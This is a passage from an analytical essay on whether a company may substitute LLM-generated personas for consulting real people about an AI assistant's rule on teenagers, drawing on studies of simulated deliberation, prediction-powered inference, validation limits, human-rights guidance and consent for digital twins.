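The company could use its personas for some things without treating their answers as public opinion. If a persona objects that a draft question about teenagers doesn't give the teenager's age, the staff can see for themselves that this is a fair point. But if 70% of the personas favour the rule, the staff can't tell from that alone whether 70% of people do. The more a use depends on the personas' answers matching real ones, the more the company needs to check them against answers from real people.

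### Before consultation

A company preparing a consultation has to decide what to ask and whom to invite, and a simulated discussion can help with both. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, Rountree and Gastil (2026) told GPT-4o to invent people with a stake in mental health care in schools and write out their discussion. A simulated teacher asked whether parents always have a right to know that their child has talked to a counsellor. A simulated principal answered that some students in unsafe homes don't want their parents involved.

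The company's rule creates the same danger, which its staff could have found this way in a few minutes, without interviewing anyone. They could then invite child-protection workers and adults who grew up in such homes. The staff could judge the point on its merits, even though no real principal had made it.

Rehearsing interviews can also show researchers whom they have left out. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 21 researchers practised interviewing simulated participants. Some then changed whom they planned to recruit, and some added follow-up questions. They also saw that a fluent answer can make a weak question hard to notice, and that themes suggested by the program might influence how they later interpreted real interviews. The company would still need to try its questions on a few real parents.

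Staff can test many drafts on personas, then take only the most promising to people. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "simulate-then-validate" and warn that it can produce many false leads. They describe a comparison with 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none.

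A false lead does limited harm if the company then tests it with people. Discarding a good draft is worse, because the people consulted will never see it. If the staff drop a version of the rule because of the personas' responses, those responses have replaced consultation on that part of the question. The staff could guard against this by including one or two rejected drafts in the real consultation.

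### An empty chair in a student assembly

Personas can also speak for absent people during a discussion. *The Empty Chair* describes a trial of this at a three-day assembly on how a university should meet its climate commitments. The 19 delegates were undergraduates who had volunteered and already cared about sustainability. The assembly included no university staff.

At an earlier assembly, the researchers had watched students struggle to play the parts of absent people, so they built a program to do it. It transcribed the discussion and sent the transcript to GPT-4o, which invented three people whom the university's policies might affect. Each had a life story, an income, a political leaning and a level of interest in sustainability, which had to be low for at least one of them. The model then wrote what each person would agree with, object to and find missing from the conversation.

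The trial lasted an hour, and the delegates worked in four groups. For the first 30 minutes they drafted questions for a panel of experts while the program recorded them. Facilitators then introduced the invented personas, and each group chose one to explore. One persona, a local business owner, complained that the students had talked a lot about advocacy and little about what their ideas would cost businesses. The program could also suggest a question the persona might ask the experts.

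The delegates generally liked the exercise. They rated it an average of 6.2 for prompting discussion of missing perspectives, 5.6 for usefulness and 5.4 for the suggested questions, apparently on a seven-point scale. Some described it as finding "blind spots on demand". Two groups adopted questions about small businesses that closely followed the program's suggestions. But the delegates rejected most of the program's questions, and some found them too general or similar to questions they already had.

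They also had doubts about the personas themselves. One delegate warned that the tool might "stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people, and wanted it to list missing points without inventing people to make them. But others thought the life stories made a problem feel real, and one wanted to hear from a business owner who seemed to represent "people like my mom". A facilitator suggested presenting the exercise openly as role play.

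Delegates reported 0.68 points more empathy for people who disagreed with them about sustainability after the exercise than before the assembly. They had also spent the day in other discussions, so the program may not have caused the change. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the program worked better than role play or a facilitator asking who was missing. The researchers also didn't ask any business owners or university staff whether the personas represented them well.

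One student valued the view of a simulated facilities worker because people in that job know where waste occurs. But GPT-4o had no information about where this university wasted energy, which the university's own facilities workers knew. The persona would have been most useful if it had led the students to invite one of them.

Rountree and Gastil would allow simulated participants to join real ones only when little is at stake, such as in a class discussion, and never as a reason to stop recruiting marginalised people. They call full substitution an "anti-democratic shortcut", yet also suggest that local governments short of funds might run simulations instead of citizens' assemblies. Little may be lost if a council could never afford an assembly, but residents would lose a good deal if a council that could afford assemblies stopped holding them.

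### Using real answers to correct simulated ones

A company can also combine personas with a survey, using a statistical method called prediction-powered inference. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it to language models in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as extra information that may or may not help.

Suppose the company had interviewed 80,000 users instead of 200 and built a persona of each. It asks all the personas about the rule on teenagers, and 70% are in favour. It then asks 200 of the interviewees themselves, chosen at random. Of these people, 52% are in favour, compared with 71% of their own personas. The personas have overstated support by 19 points, so the staff correct the total:

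estimate = average of all personas + average of (real answer − persona's answer)

= 70% + (52% − 71%) = 51%

The personas can be badly wrong without biasing this estimate, as long as their average error is about the same among the 200 as among everyone else, which random selection makes likely.

The staff could have reported 52% without using the personas. The correction is worthwhile only if it makes the estimate more precise, which depends on the correlation, r, between people's answers and their personas' answers. This correlation can be high even if the personas overstate support in general, because it measures how well they distinguish supporters from opponents.

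If the correlation is weak, the personas add more noise than information. Hullman and colleagues therefore explain a version that gives them a weight, λ:

estimate = average real answer − λ × (average of the 200 people's personas − average of all personas)

A weight of 1 gives 51% again, a weight of 0.5 gives 51.5%, and a weight of 0 ignores the personas. With the best weight and a very large number of personas, n real respondents give as much precision as n / (1 − r²) respondents would without personas, where r is the correlation. The company's 200 respondents would give as much precision as about 267 (200 / 0.75) at a correlation of 0.5, and about 208 (200 / 0.96) at 0.2.

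| Correlation between people and their personas | What 200 respondents are worth with the best weight | With a weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the personas' answers vary as much as people's. If so, giving full weight to personas with a correlation of 0.2 is worse than ignoring them. Even at 0.5, the best weight only reduces the standard error of the company's estimate from about 3.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

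Adding simulated answers to human ones has improved estimates only slightly so far. Hullman and colleagues report that when Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, the estimates were at most as precise as those from 11,275 human decisions alone. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) tested 83 questions about opinions and health from two American surveys. They gave the models only demographic and economic facts about each person. For estimates of averages, the best language-model results were equivalent to enlarging the sample by less than 3%, or about six extra respondents in a survey of 200.

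Conventional statistical models did better, with gains of about 7% to 12%, but they were trained on people's earlier answers to the same questions. The company has no such answers about its rule. Interviews might help, since they provide much more information about individuals than demographics do. Gallup could test this, because it has been interviewing members of its US panel in depth to build AI agents and can ask the same panel new questions. Gallup presents the project as a way to "deepen, not replace" its understanding of people.

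Companies could also use a model's past errors to plan a survey. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes using earlier surveys to predict which new questions will need the most real respondents. Staff might then ask fewer people about the assistant's tone and more people about teenagers.

None of this corrects for people who ignore the survey. If only 90 of the 200 reply and they feel more strongly than the rest, the corrected estimate will be skewed toward their views. It would also describe only the 80,000 interviewees, who may differ from other users. If the company asks no real people, it can't measure the personas' errors or correct for them.

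### Good results on other questions

Defenders of substitution may argue that researchers could validate personas on questions people have already answered, then use them alone on new ones. Hullman and colleagues set out what this would require. The model must not have learned the test questions in training, which would make it look more accurate than it is, and its errors must be unrelated to whatever the researcher wants to compare.

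High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals calculated from those labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. The company's personas might slightly overstate support among parents and understate it among teenagers. The total could then be right but the difference between the two groups wrong, and the staff could find out only by asking parents and teenagers. Hullman and colleagues point out that a researcher who could be confident of meeting the condition would no longer need the simulation.

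### When the company cannot ask

A company cannot consult everyone its decisions affect, so a complete ban on substitution would be too simple. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, allow for this. Under the commentary on Principle 18, companies should assess their effects on human rights before major decisions, including policy changes. They should directly consult the people who may be affected, and allow for language and other barriers. Where they can't, the commentary recommends "reasonable alternatives such as" asking trustworthy outside experts, including people from human rights groups and other civil society organisations.

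Although the words "such as" leave room for other alternatives, and the principles are older than today's chatbots, a persona that the company builds and runs is not independent of the company. A child-protection charity can ask what the company has left out, refuse to endorse the rule, or criticise it in public. Staff might reasonably use personas to prepare for a meeting with the charity, but using them to avoid the meeting would go against the purpose of the commentary.

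Sometimes a company has to act before it can consult people. Rountree and Gastil imagine a health official facing a new virus. The official has a model draft a simulated deliberation in minutes, then sends a summary to affected communities for comment within 72 hours. Real people still respond, and the simulation gives them something specific to correct. If the company found that its assistant was giving teenagers dangerous advice, it could similarly change the relevant rule that night and consult people afterwards. Urgency wouldn't justify simulating people who are merely expensive to reach, such as families without internet access whom a local charity could visit.

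Contacting people can also put them in danger, perhaps including the girl who is afraid of her father. A simulation built from earlier confidential interviews could spare her that risk but create another. Luo and colleagues observe that a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government improve services for them or plan their deportation. A model of how frightened girls hide their conversations would be just as useful to a controlling parent. People who work with such girls should therefore help decide whether to build it and who may use it.

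Nobody can interview people who do not yet exist, although the company's choices may shape the assistants they grow up with. A persona of a teenager in 2045 is not based on an interview, and nobody can check its answers against real ones. The objection that it lacks authorisation is weaker here, because future teenagers have not authorised an expert to speak for them either. An expert can at least defend her assumptions and answer for them later. The company could do more for these teenagers by making its rule easy to reverse, so that they can have a say when they are old enough to use the assistant.

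Finally, a company may have reasons it cannot disclose. It might have learned from private conversations that some teenagers stop seeking help when the assistant mentions their parents. The company could give that evidence to personas without making it public, but no outsider could judge whether their responses took sensible account of it. The company could instead describe the pattern without identifying anyone, or show the evidence to a few independent people who agree to keep it confidential. Under Principle 21, companies may protect affected people and legitimate commercial secrets in what they publish, but should still give enough information for others to judge their response.

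### Three preconditions

Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for simulations that inform public policy, and a company could adopt them too:

1. **Do not treat simulations of marginalised people as neutral technical outputs.** Developers should check them against what the communities themselves report, gather the data for adjusting them with those communities, and disclose which differences between people the model misses. If they can't, they should leave the group out of the simulation and state this prominently.
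2. **Do not simulate people without their participation.** Besides helping to design the simulation, those affected should receive its results in plain language and have a formal chance to contest how officials interpret them.
3. **Do not simulate without accountability.** The record should name who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it. The body that commissioned it should not control the validation, and affected people need a way to challenge its use.

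One reason for the first of these is that, as Luo and colleagues warn, a simulation everyone considers provisional can become an established baseline once it enters a policy record, and developers may then adjust later models to match it. Rountree and Gastil also propose that organisers disclose their prompts and how many times they ran a simulation, which would make it harder for the company to rerun its personas until it liked the result.

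Participation is the most demanding requirement. If the company brought parents and teenagers together to design a simulation of their views on one rule, it could ask them about the rule instead. The effort makes more sense for a simulation that will inform many decisions. The requirement also rules out simulating future people, and perhaps people who would be in danger if contacted, unless someone else is allowed to take part for them.

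Luo and colleagues treat the model as having failed whenever a simulation differs from a community's own reports. This is reasonable for opinions but too strict for behaviour, since people often misreport what they do. If teachers tell the company that they always check the assistant's answers and a simulation predicts that they often don't, the simulation may be right.

### Whether an old interview may answer a new question

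Researchers often reread old interviews to answer new questions. Questioning a persona goes further because it produces statements the interviewee never made. *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (2026) presents this as a benefit, since researchers can revisit completed studies with additional questions. The platform's main collection of simulated people comes from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. Anyone who downloads the data can ask simulations of these people about subjects the original survey didn't cover.

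The simulations of 1,052 people have tighter controls, which Stanford HAI described in 2025. Researchers must apply for access and give strict assurances about privacy. An audit log records each use of a simulation so that the person it represents can see what it has done. Participants can also withdraw their consent. Joon Sung Park, who led the project, compared a simulation to a person's genomic data and argued that people should own and control their simulations.

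These are sensible protections, but a log only records uses that have already happened, and it only helps people who read it. Even the more accurate simulations answered about a quarter of survey questions differently from the person they simulated, so a log may contain many opinions that its subject doesn't hold. Withdrawing stops future uses, but it can't undo a decision a company has already based on the simulation.

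An interviewee also can't consent for everyone she talks about. In one scripted question, Park and colleagues invited people to discuss arrests of "loved ones, family members, friends, or themselves". The nurse in the company's archive described girls on her ward. A persona could reveal details about these people, or use those details in its answers, even if they never spoke to a researcher.

The company should therefore ask for permission to simulate an interviewee separately from permission to analyse or publish the interview. It should explain who will question the persona, on what subjects, and whether its answers may influence decisions. The nurse might let the staff include a prediction of her answer in an anonymous total but refuse to have a chatbot speak as her. If the staff later wanted to use her persona on a sensitive subject she hadn't agreed to, they would have to write to her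 again, and could ask her the question itself in the same letter.

### What each position would require

The four positions in this debate would set different conditions for using personas in place of consultation.

| Position | Conditions for substitution |
|---|---|
| Accurate simulation is enough | On similar recent questions, the personas have come closer to people's real answers, including those of small groups, than the consultation the company could realistically hold. |
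| An informant's voice depends on the encounter | The question is close to what the interviewees discussed, they have agreed to the new use, and a named person checks the answers against their exact words. |
| Consultation gives people standing | The decision is too minor for the company to owe anyone a say, or consultation is impossible. In the second case, independent people can object, and the company consults those affected as soon as it can. |
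| Agents may speak for those who authorise them | Each person has briefed an agent on the subject and can correct or withdraw its statement before it counts. |

All four could probably accept using personas to choose the assistant's greeting, if the interviewees had agreed to this and the company had tested the personas on similar questions. None would accept the existing personas in place of consultation on the rule about teenagers. Nobody has tested the personas on comparable questions, the interviews didn't cover the subject, the company can reach many of the people affected, and the interviewees haven't briefed agents.

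Each position also gives the company a reason to write to the 200 people, and one letter could serve most of these purposes. In it, the company would explain the proposed rule and the reasons for it, and ask for each person's own answer. It would show people their personas' answers only after they had replied, so that the personas could not influence them. Each person could then explain what the persona had misunderstood, forbid its use, or brief an agent to speak for them when the proposal changed. The staff would learn how often the personas were wrong about the people who replied, but not about users the company had never interviewed. They would also owe everyone who replied an account of what they did with the answers.
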